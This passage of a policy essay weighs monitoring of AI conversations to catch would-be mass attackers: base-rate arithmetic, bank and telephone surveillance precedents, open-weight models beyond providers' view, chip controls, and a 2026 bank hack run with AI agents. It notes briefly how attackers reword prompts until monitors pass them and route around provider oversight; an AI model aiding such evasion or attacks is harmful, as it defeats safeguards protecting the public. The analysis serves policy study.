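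The other model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records of customers and transactions and report certain transactions to the government. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto identifies three features that helped the Act survive: the government needed legal process to obtain the banks' records, the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. An equivalent for AI would require companies to keep records of defined high-risk behaviour, such as attempts to develop a biological weapon.

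Banks, however, have an easier task, because they must report cash transactions above $10,000 and a computer can apply that rule without interpreting anything. No comparable number distinguishes a conversation about a real plot from one about a thriller. Banks must also keep suspicious activity reports secret from the customer, whereas the new arrangements for business users of AI send alerts to the customer.

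Courts might also strike down a law modelled on the rules for bank records. Under older decisions, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a third party such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for a mobile phone's location records, which the police now generally need a warrant to obtain. The Court considered how revealing the data were, how much they covered, and whether the phone collected them automatically, leaving people no real choice.

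Conversations with an AI are at least as revealing as a list of someone's locations, and a billion people have them. They are less automatic than location records, because a person decides to type each question. De Mello Barreto thinks they will become more automatic as AI becomes part of ordinary office software, and that blanket monitoring could be constitutionally suspect even if narrow record-keeping is not. *Carpenter* restricts what the government can demand, but it doesn't stop a company from reading its own logs and volunteering what it finds, which is apparently how the Florida case began.

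Recent state laws on advanced AI impose a different reporting duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. These laws mainly cover models that escape control, stolen weights and catastrophic harm that has already occurred. A blocked request for help with a pathogen would not normally count as an incident.

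### The arithmetic of rare plotters

Because real plotters are so rare, a law that turns flags into police reports could produce reports mostly about innocent people. In the earlier invented example, a billion people use general AI and 100 of them attempt mass destruction in a given year. A monitoring system that flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of everybody else would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter. Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare enough, which statisticians call the *base-rate problem*.

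A false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per user is optimistic. If each of a billion users sends 1,000 requests a year, the system handles a trillion requests and can wrongly flag only one in ten million to stay within that rate.

The obvious remedy is a second review. If it keeps 99 per cent of the real cases and 1 per cent of the false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 98 plotters and 1,000 innocent people remain. One in 11 people on the list is then a real plotter, which is manageable for investigators. But two plotters in a hundred escape instead of one, so if 1 per cent of unhindered attempts succeed, a successful attack happens about every 50 years instead of every hundred.

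The weak point is the assumption that the two reviews are independent, because both are based on the same conversation. Innocent people reach the second review because something they wrote looked like a plot, and much of it will look like one to the next reader too. Suppose that a tenth of the 100,000 false alarms come from people such as novelists and vaccine researchers, whose written questions are indistinguishable from a plotter's. The second review then flags 99 per cent of those 10,000 people and 1 per cent of the other 90,000, leaving 10,800 false alarms.

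| Stage | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Plotters among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 99 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Second review, fully independent | 98 | about 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Second review, a tenth of false alarms indistinguishable | 98 | about 10,800 | 1 in 111 |

A third reading of the same text would still leave about 9,800 innocent people. Information from outside the conversation would help, such as whether the person works in a laboratory or has ordered unusual materials. Police and doctors had that kind of information about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but OpenAI did not.

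Even people with good motives have a reason to widen surveillance, because the most effective way to spare innocent people from suspicion is to connect their AI conversations to other records about them. Some of these connections are much less intrusive than others. Checking whether a user flagged for biology questions has ordered synthetic DNA would reveal little about their private life compared with searching their medical records or messages.

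Nobody knows how often surveillance of AI use raises false alarms or misses real plots. The whole case for surveillance depends on the share of plotters it catches, which is the harder rate to check. A company can measure false alarms by investigating a sample of its flags, but it cannot count the plotters it never noticed. It can hire testers to imitate plotters, but the results show only how well the system catches testers. Real attempts at mass destruction are too few to provide a proper sample.

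Monitoring can still be useful despite the base-rate problem. The center that receives reports of child abuse material got about 20 million in 2024, so 100,000 flags a year worldwide would be a modest load. If one plotter could kill millions of people, it might be reasonable to quietly investigate 1,000 innocent people, or even 10,000, to find that plotter. The high share of false alarms mainly limits what the authorities may fairly do in response to a flag. A discreet background check may be acceptable, but armed raids on a thousand homes to find one plotter would be indefensible and would probably get some innocent people killed.

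### What telephone records and bank reports achieved

Governments have run mass monitoring programmes for decades, and there is some evidence of how useful two of them were. One was the National Security Agency's collection of telephone records, which covered a large share of American calls. The records contained numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. Analysts started from a number linked to a terrorism suspect and traced its contacts and their contacts.

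The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and none in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of its five members recommended ending the programme. The other two thought it still had value, partly because it could quickly show that a foreign plot had no American connections.

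Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one that left the records with the telephone companies. The new programme cost about $100 million over four years, and the board later reported that it had only twice given the FBI information the bureau did not already have.

In July 2014, by contrast, the board reported that another programme, which collected the contents of messages, had provided the first lead to previously unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases. The programme targeted about 90,000 foreigners abroad in 2013, each chosen individually.

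Like the telephone programme, provider monitoring of AI covers nearly everybody, most of whom have done nothing suspicious. But the monitor can also see the content of conversations, which telephone records never included, and this often contains the user's stated purpose. The telephone programme's poor results are therefore more a warning about collecting everything in the hope that it will be useful than a forecast for AI monitoring. AI monitoring would be meant to find unknown plotters, which is harder than following up a known lead.

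Bank reports are closer to what a reporting duty on AI companies would produce. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed its members in 2018 and found that a median of 4 per cent of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The banks want lighter rules, so a low number suits them, but Europol also found in 2017 that investigators in Europe took up only about 10 per cent of reports.

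Banks have good reason to report too much, because a bank that misses a money launderer can face an enormous fine, while an unnecessary report costs it little. The economist Előd Takáts has shown in a formal model how this can make reports less informative overall, because the authorities can no longer tell which ones the banks take seriously. Diab expects AI companies to respond to a reporting duty in the same way.

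The low follow-up rate understates the value of the reports, though. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that 72 per cent had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act in their investigations over the previous few years. A report that nobody acts on can stay in a database until an investigator searches for a name, perhaps years later. Like account bans, stored reports work better against repeat offenders such as money launderers than against a single catastrophic attack, where usually nobody knows beforehand whose name to search for.

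### Whether AI reviewers would do better

If human reviewers spent an hour on each flag, 100,000 flags would occupy about 55 full-time staff, which any large AI company could afford. But a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 10 million flags and require more than 5,000 reviewers. AI reviewers could handle that many at a small fraction of the cost. A company could then miss fewer plotters by setting its first classifier to flag anything remotely suspicious, because a more careful AI would examine every flag.

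An AI reviewer could also read an account's whole history in minutes, while a tired human might read only the flagged message and a few lines around it. This should clear many novelists, because their earlier chats will be full of plot outlines. If the company had kept the conversations, the AI reviewer might also connect the early and late stages of a project that took months. A chatbot can also ask the user what a question is for, and someone planning an attack who lies in reply has to keep the lies consistent.

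The reviews are still not independent, because a second AI sees the same text as the first and different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Patient attackers can also test and reword their questions on whatever models they have access to until the questions look harmless, and then expect to fool the reviewer too.

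AI reviewers would be most useful for dismissing false alarms when the record contains an innocent explanation. They would be less useful for catching a virologist who has turned to terrorism but asks only the questions that other virologists ask.

Removing people from the review could also make the results harder for the police to use. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched images in an email to known child abuse material, and the company reported them without an employee looking. A federal appeals court ruled that an officer needed a warrant to open them, because no private person had viewed them first. Other appeals courts have disagreed, but they relied on the near certainty of a match with a known file. An AI's opinion that a new conversation sounds like a plot is much less certain. If the police needed a warrant, they would have to show a judge probable cause.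 US courts have never put a number on that standard, but one chance in a thousand would surely fall short, and even one in 11 might not be enough without other evidence.

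## AI that runs where no provider can see it

AI providers cannot monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer or on a rented machine.

Even a few people using private copies would make successful attacks much more frequent. In the earlier invented example, monitoring that catches 99 of 100 yearly attempts leaves one successful attack a century. If 10 of the 100 plotters use private copies, the catch rate falls to about 89 per cent, and an attack succeeds about every nine years. Better classifiers would hardly help, since perfect monitoring of the other 90 would still leave one successful attack a decade. Plotters who know that companies are watching also have a reason to switch, so the share using private copies would probably grow as monitoring improved.

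Open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, and the best of them need expensive hardware, so many plotters may not bother to switch. But a state that wants to catch those who do has to look beyond the AI companies, and where it looks determines whether surveillance becomes pervasive or stays limited.

### What a state could watch instead

The numbers of parties here are rough estimates.

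| Where the state looks | Who is watched | What it learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers of model weights | A few dozen developers and a few download sites | What each model can do, perhaps who downloads it | Copies already in circulation, foreign publishers, stolen weights |
| Cloud companies | A few giants, hundreds of smaller firms, and their customers | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Small rentals, resellers, what customers compute |
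| Chip sales and locations | A few chip designers, thousands of buyers | Who owns advanced chips and where they are | Ordinary computers, smuggled chips, what the chips do |
| Private devices | Billions of people | Potentially everything they ask an AI | Old, altered or offline machines |

Controlling publishers is the least intrusive option, because a government can test a model before release without learning anything about its users. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They think that publishing such weights may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists could use them and nobody could take them back.

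Developers may already have crossed that line, since open-weight models have had time to catch up with o3, the OpenAI model that beat most expert virologists. A ban could still stop more capable models from spreading, but only if China joined it, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

A cloud company knows who pays for a machine but normally doesn't inspect what the customer runs on it. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can encrypt the work so that the cloud company can't read it. Cloud records therefore make it easy to spot a company that rents thousands of chips to train a model, but a person who rents a few to ask a downloaded model about pathogens looks like any other small customer.

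Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on controlling chips, which they want governments to treat like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the declared chips were there, and tamper-evident cameras would help them monitor the chips between visits. Changes to a chip's built-in software could let it estimate its location by timing signals from known landmarks. The estimate would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell which country the chip is in. The chip could then shut down if someone smuggled it abroad, or stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

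Their main evidence for controlling chips is a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used on a model and its performance on standard tests. This is a good reason to control who can train a powerful model, but a much weaker reason to expect chip controls to limit who can use one, because a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied.

The rest of Hendrycks and colleagues' nonproliferation plan is meant to deal with this. AI companies would protect their model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. They wouldn't have to keep out the best foreign spies, because that could take years and drive away the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. They would also use refusals, filters and monitoring, and check the identity of researchers who need access to a model's dangerous abilities. Governments would test these safeguards and make developers partly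 liable for serious misuse. The plan doesn't involve inspecting private computers, so it would do little about a dangerous model that had already escaped.

To find such a model in use, a state would have to require private devices to carry software or chips that detect it. Apple announced a similar system in 2021, in which iPhones would compare photos with known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. It dropped the plan the next year after privacy advocates objected. Checking for known AI models would be harder, because users can alter a model's weights slightly so that the file no longer matches. A reliable check would probably have to scan users' prompts and the model's answers. This would be close to Bostrom's freedom tag, at least for AI use, but it would still miss a plotter who kept an old computer offline.

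### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, someone stole personal data from several South Korean financial companies. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank one affecting 40,000. Much of what outsiders know about the attacker comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the American security firm CrowdStrike published on October 7.

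Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's main tool was ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program in which AI agents test computer systems for weaknesses. It ran mostly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in some sessions connected it to two other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Coker writes that the attacker asked Claude to help find potential buyers for the data. But Bot Mutiny notes in *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) that the published findings do not identify the model behind the remaining Claude sessions, so it is unclear how much of the attacker's activity Anthropic could have seen.

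CrowdStrike found the suspect because of his own carelessness. It traced all the attacks to one internet address, where a folder was open to anyone. A document in that folder led to a second server with more open folders, which contained his chat histories. In one chat, he had given a Telegram username and a location in Guangdong province. In another, according to *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026), he had asked an AI to write him a security researcher's CV that listed the results of the attacks. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike thinks he may be a 26-year-old but cannot confirm the link.

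Avis argues that an identity register for AI users would not have found him any better, since he was "hiding behind nothing at all". This is convincing about finding him afterwards. It is also doubtful that an identity check would have deterred him beforehand or made it harder for him to return after a ban. CrowdStrike believes he probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, in which case DeepSeek would have seen the reseller's account and not his. Strict checks on resellers could have closed that route, but he might then have run a model himself, since DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which makes GLM, have generally published their models' weights.

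His chats would have been more useful to a monitor than his passport, because they apparently showed what he was doing and included clues to who he was. A company that analysed them in time might have stopped him, but there is no public sign that any did. The case is also weak evidence about careful attackers, who don't leave their chat histories open to the internet.

After the attacks, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, called for an overhaul of the country's approach to security. Avis fears that hacks like these will become an excuse for checking the identity of everyone who uses AI. She sees Anthropic's expansion of its Cyber Verification Program on October 6 as a step in that direction. Organisations that want help with restricted security work now apply for one of three tiers, and have to prove who they are and let Anthropic keep their data. The US government helps review applicants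 for the top tier. But these requirements apply only to organisations that want such help, and Anthropic announced the expansion the day before CrowdStrike published its findings.

### What the US government has done

The United States has tightened its control of chips and of the strongest closed models, but has mostly left open-weight models alone.

Chinese companies could use advanced American chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department set out to stop this in November 2026 with a rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must check who owns or controls their customers,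 and those already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the department thinks buyers there are too likely to pass them on.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export controls. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A server with eight H100s can run most open-weight models and reaches only about 1 per cent of the threshold. The department cites the development of weapons of mass destruction as one reason for the rule, but the rule is aimed at large companies in rival countries and would not reveal a lone plotter anywhere.

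The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's *AI Diffusion Rule*, including its export category for model weights. The repeal changes little in practice, because the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. But it shows that the government can tighten its control of chips while giving up a control on models.

For the strongest closed models, the main step was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order aims to protect federal systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency devise secret tests of hacking ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts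 US AI policy toward national security*. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess these models before release.

This is officially voluntary. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that it does not approve releases. The administration showed AI companies its detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

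Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open-weight models. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that officials may still review an open-weight model if its abilities jump. Open-weight AI is also missing from a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) noted the same month in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

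Exempting open-weight models would be backwards if the purpose were to prevent misuse, because nobody can monitor them after release. The exemption is a political choice, since the government could test an American open-weight model before release as easily as a closed one. Supporters usually argue that restrictions would hurt American developers while people kept downloading Chinese models.

### Whether governments will lock AI down step by step

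In his 2026 essay *Locked Down*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht predicts that this tolerance will not last. He argues that states have always insisted on controlling the most powerful means of violence and will not let everyone have an AI that can attack infrastructure or design a pathogen. Developers can promise only that jailbreaks will be rare or that copying a model will take time, and he thinks neither promise will satisfy an intelligence official or a frightened politician.

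He expects the change to come in stages:

1. Officials ask to be involved in releases without any law behind them, and companies agree because they fear something worse. Leicht thinks the United States has already reached this stage. It imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June, and he expects no developer to release a leading model without asking again.
2. Informal habits become procedures. The NSA sees each new model first, and a four-week review becomes a chance to delay it. Officials discourage open-weight models through government purchasing rules and quiet pressure on the cloud companies that host them.
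3. In the extreme case, the government uses existing export and defence production laws to turn a private AI company into something close to a state body.

He compares the process to a ratchet. After each scare, an agency goes too far and has to retreat, but part of the new restriction survives. In the end, cloud companies would have to ask permission before hosting a model, developers before releasing one, and multinationals before sending weights abroad.

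Leicht admits that governments failed to lock down encryption. He thinks AI is different because the leading developers depend on enormous data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. A state that controlled the best AI could also use it to track chips and watch for developers who were catching up, which would make the lockdown last.

Leicht had predicted that officials from outside technology policy would make the important decisions in response to events, and the November chip rule fits his account fairly well. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Commerce Department acknowledged in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury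 and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

But scares do not always lead to tighter control, as encryption after September 11 and fertiliser after Oklahoma City showed. The exemption for open-weight models also counts against Leicht's prediction, because he expects restrictions to begin there. He could reply that it is too early to tell, and he may be right, but his prediction is hard to test if every new restriction counts as confirmation and every retreat as temporary.

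His point about infrastructure also applies mainly to companies that train and host the strongest models. Pressure on cloud companies would make large open-weight models less convenient to use, but would not affect a copy on someone's own machine. Requiring American developers to get permission from Washington would not stop Chinese developers from publishing weights.

Even if Leicht is right, almost everything he predicts would control suppliers instead of monitoring users. Most people would notice only that the best models arrived late or not at all. That is much less intrusive than reading everyone's conversations, but the danger is that a few officials could decide in secret who gets the most powerful AI. Leicht doesn't think anyone can stop the trend. He wants Congress to legislate soon, civilian agencies to stay involved and independent evaluators to do much of the testing, so that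 no single part of the government controls everything.

### How long control of suppliers can replace surveillance of users

Control of chips and cloud companies can limit private use of a dangerous model only while the model needs hardware that few people have. The largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, such a model is about 500 gigabytes, so it needs a server with at least seven 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. Smaller models already need much less memory. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip and gpt-oss-20b on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

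Suppose, for illustration, that the memory needed for a given level of ability halves every year. An ability that takes 500 gigabytes today would fit on one data-centre chip in less than three years and on a 16-gigabyte laptop in about five. If the memory requirement halved every six months, it would fit on the laptop in about two and a half years. Better laptops would shorten these times. A laptop would answer slowly, but someone with months to prepare could wait.

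Restrictions on publishers could last longer, because cheap hardware doesn't help someone who can't get the model. But they would fail permanently as soon as one capable developer anywhere published dangerous weights or a thief leaked them. They would also fail once a group that no government was watching could afford to train such a model, though limits on computing power could delay this.

If knowledge bans failed, a state that still wanted to catch plotters through their use of AI would have to monitor private devices. The pressure to do so would probably be greatest for hacking, because a state might still catch people plotting biological attacks when they tried to buy materials.

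## What surveillance puts at risk and designs meant to limit it

Bostrom briefly mentions some harms of surveillance, such as help for despotic regimes and pressure to conform, but he doesn't judge whether the protection would justify them. Comparing the two requires a common scale. His threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, is now about 1.2 billion people. A system that cut the chance of this by one percentage point over a century would save about 12 million lives on average, or 120,000 a year.

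Most harms of surveillance are small compared with the benefit of helping to prevent a catastrophe. If monitoring frightened people out of asking an AI about their symptoms, about one in 8,000 users, out of a billion, would have to die each year as a result to cancel that benefit. The exception is a government using the system to make itself impossible to remove, which could be as bad as the catastrophe or worse. The smaller harms matter more if monitoring prevents very little, and some of them would also help such a government stay in power.

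### A government that nobody can remove

*Totalitarian lock-in* is permanent rule by a regime that controls nearly all of life. Rulers usually fall because people organise against them, or because soldiers and officials stop obeying. A system that can detect a small group planning a plague can also detect one planning a strike or a coup. If AI does most of the watching, the regime also needs fewer officials, so fewer people can refuse its orders.

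Some of the best evidence that AI surveillance can help an authoritarian government keep control comes from China. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local governments' purchases of facial recognition software there with records of protests. Governments bought more of the software after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. This doesn't show that surveillance can keep a government in control forever. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million, yet the regime collapsed in 1989, when the Soviet Union would not send troops to save it.

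A worldwide system would remove much of the outside pressure that brings totalitarian regimes down. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed at a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His guess rose to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and dropped to 0.1 per cent if the number never fell. Bostrom's global governance need not mean a single state, but no country could refuse to watch its citizens, so dissidents could not escape surveillance by moving abroad.

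Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, starts from the best case, in which good people run a highly effective worldwide surveillance system with democratic consent. Even then, she expects people to think less freely and to avoid being odd. She then drops the assumptions one at a time. Without good operators, the system could entrench a tyranny. A system that misses many plots would not justify its harms, and might lead governments to neglect other defences. If some countries stay out, attackers can work from there. The power and global reach that a system therefore needs to prevent catastrophes would also make it so dangerous in the wrong hands. Brewer is not very confident in her conclusions, but thinks the harms probably outweigh the benefits.

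Whether surveillance would raise total existential risk depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose it would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If lock-in is as bad as devastation, surveillance is worthwhile as long as it adds less than nine percentage points to the chance of lock-in. But lock-in may be worse, because it is permanent by definition, while survivors of devastation might rebuild. If it is ten times as bad, the limit falls to 0.9 points. If, in addition, the chance of devastation was only 1 per cent and surveillance removed the same nine-tenths of it, the limit would be 0.09 points. The more vulnerable someone thinks the world is, the greater the risk of tyranny they can reasonably accept.

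Bostrom accepts that even an unused surveillance system risks "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that a well-intentioned system begun in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. This is plausible, because the largest American surveillance programmes followed September 11. But a finished system would also be available to whoever took power during the next panic.

Surveillance could also create more of the people it is meant to stop, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. Creeping surveillance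 could therefore produce more attackers, who would then seem to justify more surveillance. He offers the novel as a scenario and has no data on how large the effect might be.

By the earlier formula, monitoring that catches 99 per cent of attempts would have to make plotters a hundred times as numerous before it did more harm than good. If some plotters use private copies of a model and the catch rate is 89 per cent, a ninefold increase would be enough, and at 50 per cent a doubling would. Ćirković's objection is therefore serious only if monitoring misses a substantial share of attempts. He also accepts that something like the panopticon could be necessary if humanity is unlucky. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, is more hostile to surveillance, arguing that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk and that broad, fast technological progress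 can reduce it.

### Whether a narrow system can stay narrow

Bostrom's main answer to such fears is that states would need only the capacity to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. His argument does not support policing anything else.

But a majority test protects unpopular minorities poorly. In a 2013 Pew survey, 98 per cent of Nigerians said society should not accept homosexuality. That is close to the 99 per cent in Bostrom's definition, although the survey didn't measure how strongly people felt. A rule covering only mass killing would be much safer than one covering whatever nearly everybody condemns.

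Even a rule limiting surveillance to mass killing would be hard to keep to, because software that checks everybody's conversations to find the few that matter will also find tax fraud, drug dealing and plans for protests. In the earlier invented example, there is one real plotter a year for every 10 million users. A country with 10 million users would therefore have an expensive agency with almost nothing to do, while the police asked for help with crimes that happen every day. Bostrom writes that a cheap enough panopticon would probably pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement. That would make it easier to fund, but the savings depend on using it for more than preventing mass destruction.

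This *purpose creep*, the gradual spread of a system to uses its supporters did not intend, has happened with earlier surveillance powers. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after September 11, let investigators search a property and tell the owner later. In the 2013 fiscal year they made 11,129 requests under this power, of which 51 concerned terrorism and 9,401 concerned drugs. This was allowed because Congress had never limited the power to terrorism. In Britain, the council in Poole used a surveillance law associated with terrorism and serious crime to follow a family it suspected of lying about its address to get a school place. A tribunal later ruled against the council.

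Monitoring by AI companies has always been broad. Anthropic looks for fraud as well as biological weapons, and the woman arrested in Florida had allegedly threatened a shooting. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a company passes on a conversation to prevent harm, prosecutors can then use it to punish the person who wrote it. The study examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None of the companies disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral or whether it tells the user afterwards, or made clear whether its broad data-sharing terms or its narrower safety notices take precedence. A company could therefore report many more people without changing its policy. The study didn't examine actual referrals, so it can't show whether any company has done this.

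There is less evidence in AI for the last step, from crime to opinion. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026), a critique of a European proposal to scan private messages, warns that detection systems seldom keep to their original scope, but its example is an imagined care robot that reports on its owner. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to write one criticising the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Refusing a request isn't surveillance, but a system that can recognise such a request and decline it could also record who made it.

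Some monitoring stays narrow. Nuclear inspectors have watched fuel stores for more than half a century without becoming a general police force, because a camera pointed at a fuel store records little else of interest. Monitoring of AI use would cover all of it and rely on software to report only a small part. An official could widen what gets reported by editing the software's instructions, without installing new equipment.

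### What people stop asking

People who think someone is watching may avoid legal activities. Researchers call this a *chilling effect*. After Edward Snowden's surveillance revelations in June 2013, views of 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and so did Google searches for sensitive terms across 41 countries. Studies of these declines cannot fully separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of other news at the time.

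*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Every three days for six weeks, participants received a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, they had a 70 per cent chance of getting a version that mentioned data tracking. For example, one control article covered a new abortion ban in some American states, and its counterpart covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban.

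After reading about tracking, participants were less comfortable sharing an opinion, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of being comfortable fell by 13 per cent for a related web search and by 23 per cent for answering a personal question. Those who happened to receive more of these articles were less comfortable with searching overall, but not clearly less comfortable with the other two activities. The articles raised participants' sense of being watched by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so part of the effect may have come from other differences between the two versions.

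Chatbot users also censor themselves when they know someone else can read their messages. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared a paid AI account, and interviewed 36. Some avoided personal subjects or wrote more politely than they otherwise would. Others deleted their chats or opened a separate free account for private questions. But they worried about the people who shared the account, such as siblings or colleagues, not about the company or the police.

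Chatbot users seem to worry less about companies and governments. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, published in August 2026, about a third of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them. According to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*, the sample was 1,944 American adults, most of whom did not know that most services train on users' conversations by default. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it benefits from alarming people about this. But an interview study, *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), found that most participants took no precautions, and almost all shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some women feared that the government could subpoena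 their conversations about abortion, yet participants still shared sensitive details about their health.

The chilling effect on chatbot use therefore looks small so far, perhaps because many people don't know what companies do with their conversations. None of these studies randomly assigned some chatbot users to be told that the police might read their messages, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if everyone knew.

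Publicity also makes surveillance a deterrent, but through the same fear that keeps innocent people quiet. That fear has the least effect on attackers who are willing to die. A depressed man who doesn't want the police at his door, or a woman worried about abortion laws, has more to lose by typing a question to an AI. Well-publicised monitoring could silence a great many people like them before it deterred one determined attacker.

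### Stolen identities and conversations

Monitoring works better when companies know who their users are and keep what they write, but these records also give thieves more to steal. Kolas (2026), who opposes age-check laws, gives two examples of the scale of this risk in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*. Hackers stole about 70,000 images of government IDs from a contractor for the chat service Discord. Users had submitted the images to appeal wrong estimates of their age. In September 2026, a criminal service was offering 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences. The scans reportedly came from IDScan.net, which mainly checks ages in shops and other physical places. The company acknowledged that an outsider may have copied customer information.

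Theft of AI conversations could be worse than theft of card details, because an exposed secret can't be replaced like a bank card. It could also increase the danger the surveillance system was meant to reduce. A thief could blackmail a laboratory worker with access to pathogens, or study which conversations were flagged to learn how to evade the classifiers. Brewer adds that people who want to cause great harm would have a reason to seek jobs inside the surveillance system.

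Outsiders can also exploit the access that governments demand for themselves. American officials disclosed in 2024 that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The 1994 law on tappable networks had required the companies to give law enforcement such access.

### Designs that limit what the watcher learns

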